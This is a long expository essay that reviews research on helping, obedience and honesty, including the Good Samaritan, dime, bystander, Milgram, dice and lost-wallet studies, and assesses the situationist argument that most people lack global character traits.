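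Anthony Greenwald, a psychologist, disputed the conclusion in 1975 in a comment titled *Does the Good Samaritan Parable Increase Helping?* If the true rates of helping were 53 and 29 percent, the observed counts would be about three times as probable as they would be if both rates were 40 percent. This is weak evidence that the parable increased helping, and the ratio slightly overstates it because the rates of 53 and 29 percent come from the data.

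The topic of the talk correlated .25 with helping and hurry correlated −.37. Only the correlation with hurry was statistically significant, but with 40 people, the two are too close in size to show which influence was stronger.

However, the students with the parable happened to be slightly less hurried as a group, which by itself would have produced about 5 points of the 24-point gap. Darley and Batson also concede that the results leaned toward an effect, and in a more careful passage they say only that thinking about norms of helping mattered less than they and many others would have expected. That is a fair reading, but the textbooks picked up the bolder version.

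### Religiosity and the way students helped

Darley and Batson reduced the questionnaires to three scales, which measured religion as a means to other ends, as an end in itself, and as a "quest", or continuing search for meaning. None of the scales predicted who would help. Their correlations with helping were −.03, .06 and −.03.

With 40 people, however, a correlation of −.03 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.34 to .28, so the experiment could easily have missed a relationship as strong as Mischel's personality coefficient of .20 to .30. The scales measured kinds of religiosity, and the students had all chosen to train at a seminary. Nobody measured how compassionate they were or observed the same student a second time.

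The scales were related to how students helped. Among the 16 helpers, those who scored high on religion as quest tended to offer more tentative help (a correlation of −.53). Most of this correlation came from the students with a helping score of 5, who would not accept it when the man said he was all right. Some had a plan, such as taking him for coffee or telling him about the strength he could find in Christ, and carried on with it whatever he said. He had to ask them several times to leave, and grew increasingly worried that the next student would arrive. Helpers who agreed strongly with traditional Protestant doctrine were more likely to behave this way (a correlation of .63).

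Darley and Batson first called this style of helping rigid, then wondered whether "different" was a fairer word, since these helpers were responding to what they took to be the man's underlying needs, while the others responded to what he said he needed. They suggest that people decide instantly whether to stop and that the situation largely controls this decision, but that personality has more time to influence how they help.

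The suggestion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from 16 people, and the researchers found it by looking for patterns after their original prediction had failed. They divided the scores in a new way, then tried one of the six scales from which they had built the original three. Such searches often find strong correlations by chance.

### Why students walked past

In interviews afterwards, almost all the hurried students mentioned the man as someone who, on reflection, might have needed help. According to Darley and Batson, many of them had seen a figure in the doorway but had not interpreted it as a person in distress while they were near him. Time pressure had narrowed what they took in, so they did not see that they had an ethical decision to make, as the experimenters had designed the situation to require.

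Other students did seem to have decided against stopping, and they arrived at the second building agitated and anxious. Darley and Batson point out that these students were hurrying to help the experimenter, who was depending on them, so stopping for the man meant letting the experimenter down. They conclude, "Conflict, rather than callousness, can explain their failure to stop."

These accounts describe different kinds of people. A student who never realized the man needed help did not override any concern for him, whereas one who noticed and hurried on had weighed one obligation against another, perhaps badly. The evidence for both accounts comes from what students said or showed afterward. Someone who has just walked past a groaning man has an obvious motive to say he hadn't realized anything was wrong. The visible agitation of some students is harder to dismiss as an excuse, but it doesn't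 show what they were thinking in the alley.

### Later research on hurry

A direct replication of Darley and Batson's experiment would settle a good deal, but there seems to be none on record. *Studies published in the 1970s*, part of an atlas of replication attempts kept by the open-research organization FORRT, covers 64 studies and does not include theirs.

The closest later test, Kozlov and Johansen's *Real Behavior in Virtual Environments* (2010), used a video game. Participants had to find their way out of a virtual labyrinth under high or low time pressure, and in each room a computer-generated figure asked for help. Participants under high pressure helped significantly less often. The result supports the idea that hurry reduces helping, but ignoring an animated figure wrongs no one. The figures also asked for help outright, so the experiment left out the ambiguity that Darley and Batson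 thought so important.

Research on time pressure and generosity has produced mixed results. *The effect of time pressure and ego depletion on young children's helping* reviews experiments with adults, many of them economic games in which players divide or pool money. People under time pressure cooperated more in some of these experiments and chose more selfishly in others. The games differ from the Good Samaritan experiment, where stopping to help in the alley took time that the hurried student lacked. A player under time pressure has less time to think, but being generous doesn't make the player late for anything.

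If lateness reduces helping because stopping takes time, people should help more when they do not feel that helping takes time away from them. *Nonzero-Sum Time Perception Is Associated with Greater Willingness to Help* reports that participants who recalled an occasion when time spent on someone else had not felt like a loss to themselves were willing to give a friend more of their time than participants in a control condition. This study measured stated willingness to help friends, whereas the Good Samaritan experiment observed whether people helped a stranger in a doorway. Still, the results make it more believable that late people help less for the ordinary reason that they have something to lose by stopping.

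### A dime in a phone booth

In 1972 Alice Isen and Paula Levin published an experiment on people using a public telephone at a shopping plaza. The researchers left a dime in the phone's coin return for some callers but not for others. As each caller came out, a woman working with the researchers dropped a folder of papers in the caller's path. Fourteen of the 16 people who had found a dime helped her pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who had not.

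Doris opens his 1998 article with this result. He imagines Jeff, a greedy property investor, and Nina, a political activist who takes in stray cats. He predicts from the experiment that Jeff will probably help if he finds a dime and that Nina very probably won't if she doesn't find one. Only three of the 41 callers departed from what most others in the same condition did, which leaves almost no room for character to make a difference. But Isen and Levin did not identify which callers were greedy or caring, so the prediction about Nina assumes that their result holds for caring people in particular.

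A difference this large should be easy to find again. Researchers often express such results as an odds ratio. The odds of helping were 14 to 2 with a dime and 1 to 24 without, and dividing the first by the second gives 168. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the dime made no difference. Hartmann, Azevedo and colleagues, in *Replications & Reversals*, a collection of replication results that many volunteers contributed to, calculated the same measure for later studies:

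| Study | Participants | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Isen and Levin, 1972 | 41 | 168 |
| Blevins and Murphy, 1974 | 51 | 0.9 |
| Weyant and Clark, 1977, first study | 64 | 4.2 |
| Weyant and Clark, 1977, second study | 106 | 0.7 |
| Batson and colleagues, 1979 | 40 | 4.3 |

According to the collection itself, nobody has consistently validated its entries, and the figure for Weyant and Clark's first study leaves out two of its conditions. Still, no later odds ratio is close to the original. The two that show more helping after finding a dime come from small samples, and in the largest study people who found a dime were slightly less likely to help.

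Other attempts to find the effect also failed. In Levin and Isen's 1975 follow-up, the helpful act was mailing an apparently lost letter. According to FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, Weyant and Clark found that people with a dime mailed the letter no more often than people without one. *Feeling Good and Helping* (1973) describes two field studies of people who received a small, unearned reward, and neither found a relationship between the reward and later helping.

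In Isen and Levin's study, 14 of the 16 callers who found a dime helped, compared with 1 of the 25 who didn't find one. Even in a sample of 41, a difference that large would hardly ever arise by chance. Something about the callers, the setting or the way the researchers ran the study probably produced it, but the later experiments don't show what. An effect that depends on such unknown details can't support a general claim that a dime determines who is kind.

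The broader idea behind the experiment, that people in a good mood help more, has better support. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 1988 meta-analysis by Carlson and colleagues, which combined 61 results from 34 papers and found a moderate average difference of .54 standard deviations. This may be an overestimate if researchers published only the studies that found an effect.

Miller (2010), in *Character Traits, Social Psychology, and Impediments to Helping Behavior*, describes a 1997 study of helping in shopping malls by Robert Baron. Baron found that between 12.5 and 25 percent of people helped near places such as clothing stores, while between 45 and 61 percent helped just after passing shops that smelled of cookies or cinnamon rolls. He attributed the difference to mood. But Baron compared people in different places, and those near a bakery may differ from those near a clothing store in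 other ways, including how rushed they are.

Some influences that look just as slight make moral sense. Miller also describes an experiment in which Miho Toi and Daniel Batson played psychology students a recorded interview with Carol Marcy, a fictional classmate who had broken both legs in a car accident and feared failing the course. They told half the students to listen objectively and the other half to imagine how Carol felt. When Carol later asked for help with the lecture notes she had missed, 33 percent of the objective listeners volunteered, compared with 71 percent of those who had imagined her feelings. The two groups' instructions differed by only two sentences, but the difference wasn't trivial, because those sentences directed attention to another person's suffering, and a compassionate person ought to respond to that.

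### Bystanders

Research on bystanders began after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 and the story that 38 witnesses had failed to help her. Manning and colleagues, in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, call this story a modern parable, the opposite of the Good Samaritan, in which a group overwhelms the will of the individual. They argue that its constant repetition limited what psychologists thought to investigate about helping.

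Philosophers cite Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin's 1969 "lady in distress" study more than any other experiment from this research. Participants heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room, then cries of pain, as though a bookcase had fallen on her. Of those who were alone, 70 percent did something to help, compared with 7 percent of those sitting with a stranger who did not react.

The usual explanation is diffusion of responsibility: each person feels less obliged to act when others could act instead. The stranger in this experiment also gave participants a reason to think that nothing serious had happened, because he heard the scream and stayed seated. In a 2005 paper described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver argue that people in such situations are confused and afraid of embarrassing themselves, and that they underestimate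 how strongly this fear affects them. On that account, the participants' own beliefs and fears made them less likely to help, and the stranger mattered because he influenced what they thought.

Latané and Rodin's stranger was unusually discouraging because he ignored the emergency completely. Other people's presence has a much smaller effect on average. In a 2011 meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, the presence of bystanders reduced helping by an average of .35 standard deviations across studies with about 7,700 participants in total. The reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies, likely in part because they are harder to mistake for something harmless, so people rely less on others to interpret them.

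Philpot and colleagues (2019) analyzed 219 security-camera recordings of real incidents of aggression in public places in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 percent of the incidents. On average, 16.29 bystanders were present and 3.76 of them intervened.

This result can look like a refutation of the bystander effect, but it answers a different question. Latané and Rodin measured how likely one person was to act. Philpot and colleagues' headline figure is how likely a victim was to get help from anyone. If *n* bystanders each help with probability *p*, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them helps is

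1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If sixteen bystanders each had only a 7 percent chance of helping and decided independently, the victim would have a 69 percent chance of receiving help, almost the same as with a single bystander who had a 70 percent chance of helping. Real bystanders watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a victim can still be likely to get help from a crowd of mostly passive people.

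The recordings suggest that about 23 percent of the people present intervened (3.76 divided by 16.29). Without comparable incidents that had only one witness, nobody can tell from these figures whether the others stayed back because of the crowd or because three or four people were already dealing with the fight. The recordings do count against the picture, which grew out of the Genovese story, of crowds that watch while nobody does anything.

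### The effects on a common scale

Once converted to correlations, the results can be compared with one another and with the trait correlations in the previous section. The correlation for the passive stranger assumes that Latané and Rodin's two groups were the same size.

| Influence | Original result | As a correlation | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry | 63, 45 and 10 percent | .37 | Less helping under time pressure in a video game |
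| Finding a dime | 88 against 4 percent | .85 | Mostly failed replications; .26 for good mood in general |
| A passive stranger | 70 against 7 percent | .65 | .17 for the presence of bystanders in general |

The dime effect has not held up at anything near its original size, and there is no good reason to believe that finding a coin reliably makes people helpful. The original correlation of .85 should have raised suspicion from the start, since it is about twice as large as any of the well-known situational effects that Funder and Ozer converted to correlations. Good mood probably increases helping, but by a moderate amount at most.

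The bystander effect is real but modest, with a correlation of .17. By Rosenthal and Rubin's method of interpretation, this is equivalent to about 59 people in 100 helping when alone and 41 in 100 when others are present. A stranger who pointedly ignores an emergency may well have a stronger influence.

Hurry very likely reduces helping as well, since the original result, the video game and common sense all support this. The size of the effect is unknown, because the only measurement in a realistic setting comes from those 40 students. The data lean toward thinking about the parable making people more likely to help, but the question is still open.

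The average effects of bystanders and good mood, .17 and .26, are no larger than Mischel's personality coefficient.

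## Internalized norms under authority and when no one is watching

The helping experiments concerned a loose duty. Most people think they should help a stranger in trouble, but they disagree about how serious the trouble must be and how much help it requires. The norms against hurting an innocent person and against lying for money are clearer, and nearly everyone accepts them. But a person can accept a norm without internalizing it, which means following it as their own standard, without needing reward, punishment or an observer. A boy who leaves the cake alone only while his mother is in the kitchen knows the rule but hasn't internalized it.

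An internalized norm is tested by strong pressure to break it, for instance from an employer or an official, and by chances to break it in secret. A person can pass one test and fail the other. For example, an accountant who would never pad her own expenses, even if nobody checked them, may still sign a false statement when her director insists.

### Strong and weak situations

Situational strength is how strongly a situation signals and enforces one course of action. At a red light, cautious and reckless drivers both stop. At a yellow light the rule is less definite, and reckless drivers are more likely than cautious ones to speed up. In 1973 Mischel wrote that a situation is strong when people all understand it the same way, expect the same response to be right, have enough incentive to give that response and are able to give it. He predicted that traits would matter less in strong situations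 than in weak ones.

This prediction follows partly from arithmetic. If nearly everyone does the same thing, there are few differences for a trait to predict. Suppose one normally distributed trait completely determined who obeyed an order, so that everyone above a certain level obeyed and everyone below it refused. If 65 percent of people obeyed, the trait would correlate .78 with obedience. If 97.5 percent obeyed, the correlation would be only .37, even though the trait still determined every decision.

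Evidence for the prediction is mixed. Rustin Meyer, Reeshad Dalal and Silvia Bonaccio (2009) combined studies of job performance and found that conscientiousness predicted it better in occupations that leave people more freedom. But in *The Strong Situation Hypothesis*, published the same year, William Cooper and Michael Withey looked for direct tests of the idea, which psychologists had long treated as established, and found little support for it. In 2017 Ulrike Maaß and Matthias Ziegler found that the strength of the cues made no difference to how well narcissism predicted self-promotion.

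### Orders to hurt someone

Psychologists often cite Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which he ran at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, as the classic example of a strong situation. *The Obedience Experiments*, a chapter by the psychologist Stephen Gibson, describes the standard procedure. Each participant arrived for what he believed was a study of punishment and learning, and met a second man who secretly worked for Milgram. A rigged draw made the second man the learner and the participant the teacher. The experimenter strapped the learner to electrodes in the next room. He seated the teacher at a machine with levers marked from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15, and gave him a sample shock of 45 volts, the only real one in the experiment. The teacher had to test the learner's memory for pairs of words and give a stronger shock after each wrong answer.

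The learner began to yelp at 75 volts and demanded to be let out at 150. After 300 volts he refused to answer, and from 345 volts on, the teacher heard nothing from him. Whenever the teacher hesitated, the experimenter could use four prods in order, beginning with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the session ended.

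Philosophers usually cite experiment 5, in which the learner also mentioned a heart complaint beforehand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 80 percent of participants went to at least 270 volts, when the learner was screaming in agony, and 65 percent went to 450. Forty men took part, so eight stopped before 270 volts, six stopped later, and 26 continued to the end.

These men behaved differently from one another, although a strong situation should produce uniform behavior. The experimenter was telling them to go on while the learner begged them to stop, so the signals conflicted. In *Moral Character and Social Science Research*, Montmarquet (2003) argues that even this experiment reveals differences of character, because people needed different amounts of pressure to do the same thing. The men did differ in when they refused, but Milgram saw each of them in only one session,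 so the difference could also have come from a passing mood or from how convincing each man found the setup.

### What changed the rate of obedience

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment and left several out of his book. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, recovered the counts from his archive, including these:

| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Participant reads the questions, another man gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
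| Experiment 5: learner in the next room, heart complaint | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on a shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Learner is the participant's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the level of every shock | 1 of 40 |

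Obedience fell as the victim came closer and as the experimenter moved away. It also collapsed when authority was divided. In one version, two experimenters gave contradictory orders once the shocks reached 150 volts, and all 20 participants stopped there or one step later. (Haslam and colleagues count four of the 20 as obedient, because they use a second part of the session in which participants could continue to 450 volts.)

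The last row of the table matters most for internalized norms. These participants had the same machine, and nobody would have objected to their using the strongest shocks, yet 95 percent of them never gave a shock as strong as 150 volts. Most people evidently had a norm against hurting the learner and kept to it when no one pressed them to break it. The orders, rather than cruelty, explain what happened in experiment 5.

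Smaller differences between versions of Milgram's experiment are weaker evidence that the situation affected obedience. When Milgram repeated experiment 5 with different actors, 20 of 40 participants obeyed instead of 26. When he moved it from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, 19 did. The drop in Bridgeport was hardly larger than the one that followed a change of actors, though textbooks often present it as evidence that a prestigious setting increases obedience. Haslam and colleagues found no effect of the setting when they analyzed 21 versions together. Across these versions, 43.6 percent of 740 participants went to the maximum, and 14 features of the situation left most of the variation between individuals unexplained.

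### Whether participants believed in the shocks

According to *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, obedience involves, among other things, a demand that the person sees as immoral and a feeling of conflict about it. A participant who had seen through the deception felt no such conflict, so we can't infer from his behavior how firmly he held a norm against causing pain.

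Gina Perry and colleagues examined this possibility in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, using an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who did not. Dolan (2019) reports in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* that the team used 656 questionnaires and that 56 percent of the respondents had refused to continue at some point. Perry says believers were two and a half times as likely as others to refuse.

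In *True believers*, Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) reject participants' disbelief in the shocks as a general explanation of Milgram's results. In their Scientific American article, *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, they report that obedient and defiant participants had very similar levels of belief that the shocks were real, and ask why people would have been so upset if they had known the shocks were fake. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Doris relies on Milgram in his case against global traits and Perry wrote a book attacking the experiments.

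Some of the disagreement is about whom to count as a believer. Gizmodo reports that Milgram put the proportion of participants who believed the shocks were real at 75 percent, while Perry puts it at about half. In his 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram reported that 56 percent of all participants said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks, and another 24 percent said they had had some doubts but thought he probably was. Perry's figure roughly matches the full believers alone, while Milgram's includes those who had doubts.

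Full belief was more common among defiant participants (62.5 percent) than among obedient ones (47.9 percent), so about 62 percent of full believers defied the experimenter, compared with 48 percent of everyone else. This gap is much smaller than Perry's "two and a half times", which presumably comes from a statistical model rather than the raw percentages. Disbelief probably raised obedience somewhat, but about 38 percent of those who said they had fully believed in the shocks still went to the end. The true effect may be smaller still, because participants answered after learning of the deception, and those who had given every shock had a motive to remember having doubts.

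### Why people went on

Milgram argued that a person who enters a hierarchy passes into an "agentic state", in which he sees himself as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feels responsible for what he does. The learner's cries create strain, and the participant refuses to continue if the strain outweighs whatever binds him to the experimenter. The theory fits the effects of distance well. But Milgram worked it out after he had seen the results, and almost any pattern of obedience can be described afterwards as a balance of strain and binding forces.

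Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam who wrote *Meta-Milgram*) think Milgram's participants obeyed because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific aims. On this view, the men still judged for themselves and came to believe they were contributing to something worthwhile. In *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, Haslam and Reicher trace their doubts about blind conformity to research on mock prisons.

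In the 1971 Stanford prison study, Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned male students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison. He stopped the study after six days because some guards had become abusive. Zimbardo took a leading role in the prison, and later archival research found that his team had told the guards how to treat the prisoners. The study is therefore not good evidence that ordinary people turn cruel simply because of their role, and critics have called on textbook authors to drop it.

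Haslam and Reicher ran a similar study with the BBC but gave the guards no such leadership. Participants did not automatically conform to their roles, and the prisoners, once they saw themselves as a group, successfully challenged the guards. Later a new group formed and planned a much harsher regime. Haslam and Reicher attribute its members' actions to commitment to the group rather than passive obedience.

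Evidence that Milgram's participants identified with science is weaker. In *Shock Treatment*, present-day observers read about versions of Milgram's experiment and estimated how much each would lead people to identify with the experimenter or the learner. Their estimates tracked the obedience rates closely, but they were guesses made decades later, and Milgram never measured identification. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, using an online task modeled on Milgram's. In two studies, people who thought they were advancing neuroscience completed more trials than people who thought they were advancing social science. A third study did not find this difference.

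Recordings from Milgram's laboratory fit the theory less well. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) describes Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz's analysis of interviews that the experimenter held immediately after 91 sessions. Of the 46 obedient participants, 72 percent said at least once that the learner had not really been harmed. Just under 60 percent said they had been following instructions, and fewer than 25 percent mentioned the importance of the experiment.

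Not all of the 72 percent had seen through the deception. One man told the experimenter, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me." He may well have believed in the shocks and trusted the experimenter to prevent any serious injury. Someone who reasons like this still accepts that hurting people is wrong but lets another person decide whether anyone is getting hurt.

*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports on David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's study of 136 recorded sessions. Obedient participants broke the rules of the memory test in 48.4 percent of their shock sequences, most often by reading the next question aloud while the learner was screaming. Participants who later refused to continue broke them in 30.6 percent of the sequences they completed. People devoted to the science would probably have taken more care with the test.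 But some of the difference may be because rule-breaking rose sharply once the learner began to protest, and obedient participants sat through far more of that part of the session. The tapes also can't show whether obedient participants talked over the screams out of indifference or because they could not bear to listen.

### Replications and the people who refused

Ethical rules now prevent an exact repetition of Milgram's experiment. Jerry Burger's *Replicating Milgram* (2009) therefore stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to be released. In Milgram's experiment 5, 33 of 40 participants (82.5 percent) went past that point, and 26 of those 33 continued to the end. Burger found that 28 of 40 (70 percent) were willing to continue past 150 volts. The difference is not a precise measure of how much people have changed, because Burger screened out anyone whom the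 procedure might distress and told participants repeatedly that they could leave and keep their payment.

In Poland, Dariusz Doliński, Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues (2017) used a procedure similar to Milgram's and found that 90 percent of 80 participants pressed the last of ten levers. Doris, Niemi and Machery count 20 replications, though some only loosely resemble the original. In one, participants followed orders to upset job applicants until the applicants failed a test. Milgram's main finding, that many people will harm someone on instruction, has held up far better than the dime experiment.

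Milgram's finding about rebellious peers is less secure. In his version, only 4 of 40 participants went to the end after two fellow teachers refused. When Burger had one fellow teacher refuse early on, 19 of 30 were still willing to continue. The procedures differed in too many ways to explain the different results. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) suggests that obedience may also depend on whether the participant has actually taught the learner anything before testing him.

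A few researchers have asked whether any trait predicts refusal. In 1966 Alan Elms and Milgram compared 20 obedient with 20 defiant participants and found that the obedient ones scored higher on a questionnaire measuring authoritarian attitudes. Burger's more empathic participants voiced reluctance sooner but were no more likely to refuse. In his standard condition, people who refused had a stronger desire for control over their own lives than those who obeyed.

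In *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (2015), Laurent Bègue and colleagues interviewed 66 people eight months after they had taken part in a fake television game show built on Milgram's design. Those who scored higher on agreeableness and conscientiousness, traits most people value in others, had given stronger shocks. Perhaps conscientious people had also internalized a norm of finishing what they had agreed to do, and in the studio this conflicted with the norm against hurting others.

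Since 65 percent of participants obeyed and the rest refused, there was enough variation for a trait to predict who would refuse. The weak and scattered results are therefore some evidence against the view that compassion predicts refusal. But the samples were small, and the researchers mostly used general personality questionnaires. None of them measured how compassionately the same people behaved in other situations.

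### Private dice and coins

Researchers who study secret cheating need a task in which each person can lie without being detected, but researchers can still infer from the group's results how much lying there was. In *Lies in Disguise* (2013), Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi used a die for this purpose. Students rolled it in private and reported the number. They received one Swiss franc for reporting a one, two for a two, and so on up to five, but nothing for a six.

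If everyone had told the truth, each number would have made up about 16.7 percent of the reports, but 35 percent of students reported a five and only 6.4 percent reported a six. No one gains by falsely claiming a six, so these reports presumably came from honest people. Honest people roll a six one time in six, so about 6 × 6.4, or 38 percent, of the students would have reported their roll truthfully. By similar reasoning, around 20 percent would have claimed a five regardless of the roll. Fours were also more common than chance would produce, so some students lied but did not claim the highest payoff.

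Coin flips work the same way. About 50 of every 100 people should flip tails, so if heads wins a prize and 60 of them report heads, about 10 of those 50 lied.

In *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of the money they could have gained by lying, so most cheated much less than they safely could. But the average does not show how many people lied, because it could be the same whether a quarter of them lied as much as possible or everyone lied a little.

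Another meta-analysis, *The Truth About Lies* by Philipp Gerlach, Kinneret Teodorescu and Ralph Hertwig (2019), covered 565 experiments, including other types of cheating task. It confirmed that both the situation and the person matter, but found signs of publication bias. Gerlach and colleagues found that the size of the reward affected dishonesty, whereas Abeler and colleagues found that raising the stakes made almost no difference to what people reported.

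Internalized norms explain only part of this restraint. Abeler and colleagues ran further experiments to compare explanations and concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest. A student who claims a five runs no risk of punishment, but the experimenter may suspect him. Claiming a four looks less suspicious, which could be why some people settled for it. Because the rolls are private, researchers also can't tell which individuals lied, so a single roll is weak evidence of anyone's character. However, questionnaire scores for Honesty–Humility, a personality dimension that covers sincerity and fairness, do predict cheating to some extent.

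Reminding people of a norm is no substitute for internalization. The Good Samaritan experiment left it unclear whether a text about helping makes people help, but the evidence on cheating is firmer. In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that students who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a problem-solving task. Twenty-five laboratories repeated the experiment in 2018 with a total of 5,786 participants. In the main analysis, people who had recalled the commandments claimed to have solved very slightly more problems than people who had recalled books they had read, a difference well within the range of chance.

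### Lost wallets

Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal and colleagues (2019) studied the question outside the laboratory in *Civic Honesty Around the Globe*. Their assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, post offices, museums and public offices in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each time, the assistant gave the wallet to an employee at the counter, claimed to have found it in the street, and left. Each wallet was a transparent case that contained a key, a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of about $13.

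Employees contacted the owner in 40 percent of cases when there was no money in the wallet and in 51 percent when there was. Reporting was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum, about $94. Reporting rates there were 46 percent without money, 61 percent with the small sum and 72 percent with the large one. Economists and members of the public asked to predict the results mostly expected the opposite.

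Writing an email takes effort, so an employee who ignored an empty wallet may have been busy or lazy rather than dishonest. The increase in reporting when wallets held money is more revealing, because money makes keeping the wallet more tempting. Cohn and colleagues think that people don't want to see themselves as thieves, and that keeping $94 feels more like theft than keeping a shopping list. Some concern for the owner was also involved, since reporting fell by about 9 percentage points when the researchers left out the key, which is useful only to its owner.

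The percentages are less suitable for comparing countries. In 2023 Qian Yang and colleagues repeated the study in China and counted wallets that employees had kept safe for the owner as well as emails. Email rates were about as low as in the original study, but far more wallets were recoverable. An employee who puts a wallet in a drawer and waits has not broken a norm against stealing. The employees also knew that whoever handed over the wallet might come back, so they were not acting in perfect secrecy.

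### Moral identity and the limits of internalization

If internalization explains honest conduct, people who have internalized moral norms more deeply should behave more honestly. Psychologists usually measure how deeply people have internalized these norms through moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's self-image. In a widely used questionnaire by Karl Aquino and Americus Reed (2002), people read a list of qualities such as caring, fair and honest, then rate statements about how much having these qualities matters to them.

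Steven Hertz and Tobias Krettenauer (2016), in *Does Moral Identity Effectively Predict Moral Behavior?*, combined 111 studies and found an average correlation of .22 between moral identity and moral behavior. By Rosenthal and Rubin's method, if 200 people were split evenly by the strength of their moral identity, about 61 of the 100 with the stronger identity would be in the better-behaved half, compared with 39 of the other 100. Correlations were higher in studies where people also reported their own behavior, so the link with observed conduct is probably weaker than .22. But nearly everyone says that being honest and kind matters to them, which makes it hard to distinguish between people with a questionnaire. A norm that almost everyone has internalized could also govern a great deal of behavior without producing much of a correlation.

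When Milgram let 40 participants choose their own shock levels, only one used the maximum, so a questionnaire could hardly have predicted who would. The norm against hurting the learner restrained the other 39 without any threat or reward. In experiment 5, a man in authority kept insisting that the shocks did no lasting damage and that the work must go on, and 26 of 40 participants went to the maximum. Those who lied about dice and those who obeyed in Milgram's experiment seem to have escaped their own standards in similar ways, either by keeping the wrong small enough to live with or by letting someone else say that it was not a wrong. An internalized norm protects best against temptation that a person recognizes, and much less well when a trusted authority redescribes the act, the victim is out of sight and each step is only slightly worse than the last, as with Milgram's 15-volt increments.

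## The argument that most people lack global traits

Doris and Harman used the experiments on helping and obedience to argue that most people have neither the virtues nor the vices that others see in them. Psychologists had been asking how well traits predict behavior, but Doris and Harman asked whether people behave consistently enough for words like "compassionate" and "cruel" to be true of them at all.

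### Three claims about personality

Doris set out situationism in 1998 as three claims. One is that behavior varies across a population more because situations differ than because people differ. It is therefore usually safest to predict that a person in a particular situation will do what most others would.

The evidence for this claim depends on which comparison is used. Funder and Ozer converted famous situational effects to correlations of about .40, roughly the upper limit for traits. Alfano's *A plague on both your houses* relies on work by Rauthmann and colleagues (2014) that favors situations much more. Eight features of situations, such as whether a job must be done or whether someone could be deceived, accounted for 24 to 74 percent of the variance in behavior, compared with 3 to 18 percent for the main personality traits. These figures correspond to correlations of about .49 to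 .86 for situations and .17 to .42 for traits. However, some of the eight features, such as whether a situation is enjoyable or provokes anxiety, depend partly on who is in it, so the comparison may attribute some of the influence of personality to situations.

Doris's second claim is that the evidence does not support robust, or global, traits. A person whom others call honest will often fail to act honestly when faced with a series of situations that all call for honesty but differ in other ways.

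Doris's third claim is that good and bad local traits exist side by side in the same person, so that a local disposition to honesty often accompanies local dispositions to dishonesty. He calls such a personality fragmented. Followers of Aristotle, by contrast, tend to expect that a generous person is more likely to be compassionate than callous.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A man who was both generous and cowardly in every situation would have two global traits, one good and one bad. People and situations could also influence behavior equally on average even if nobody was reliably honest. The case against global traits depends on the second claim and could succeed even if the other two were false.

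### From the experiments to the conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reconstruction of the argument by the philosopher Christian Miller:

1. If most people had the traditional virtues and vices as global traits, suitable experiments would show most people behaving in a certain way.
2. Suitable experiments do not show most people behaving in that way.
3. Therefore, most people do not have the traditional virtues and vices as global traits.

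The conclusion follows if both premises are true. "A certain way" means acting in keeping with a virtue or vice across different kinds of situations, including unfavorable ones. Swanson, in *John Doris' Excellence Adventure*, explains why unfavorable situations matter to Doris. If everyone in a church puts money in the collection box every Sunday, one member's gift is poor evidence that she is charitable. Her behavior is more informative when most others give nothing.

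Doris and Harman concentrated on compassion because psychologists had run so many experiments on helping. They expected research on other virtues to give similar results. Most people did help in some conditions, but Doris and Harman objected that people responded to the wrong things. A compassionate person should respond to a man's screams without needing a stranger's permission.

Doris and Harman thought that the evidence justifies believing that most people lack global virtues. This is a stronger claim than saying that nobody has yet proved that such virtues are common. Doris accepted that the experiments leave room for a few people who are truly virtuous or vicious, and both accepted that behavior can be stable when the same kind of situation recurs.

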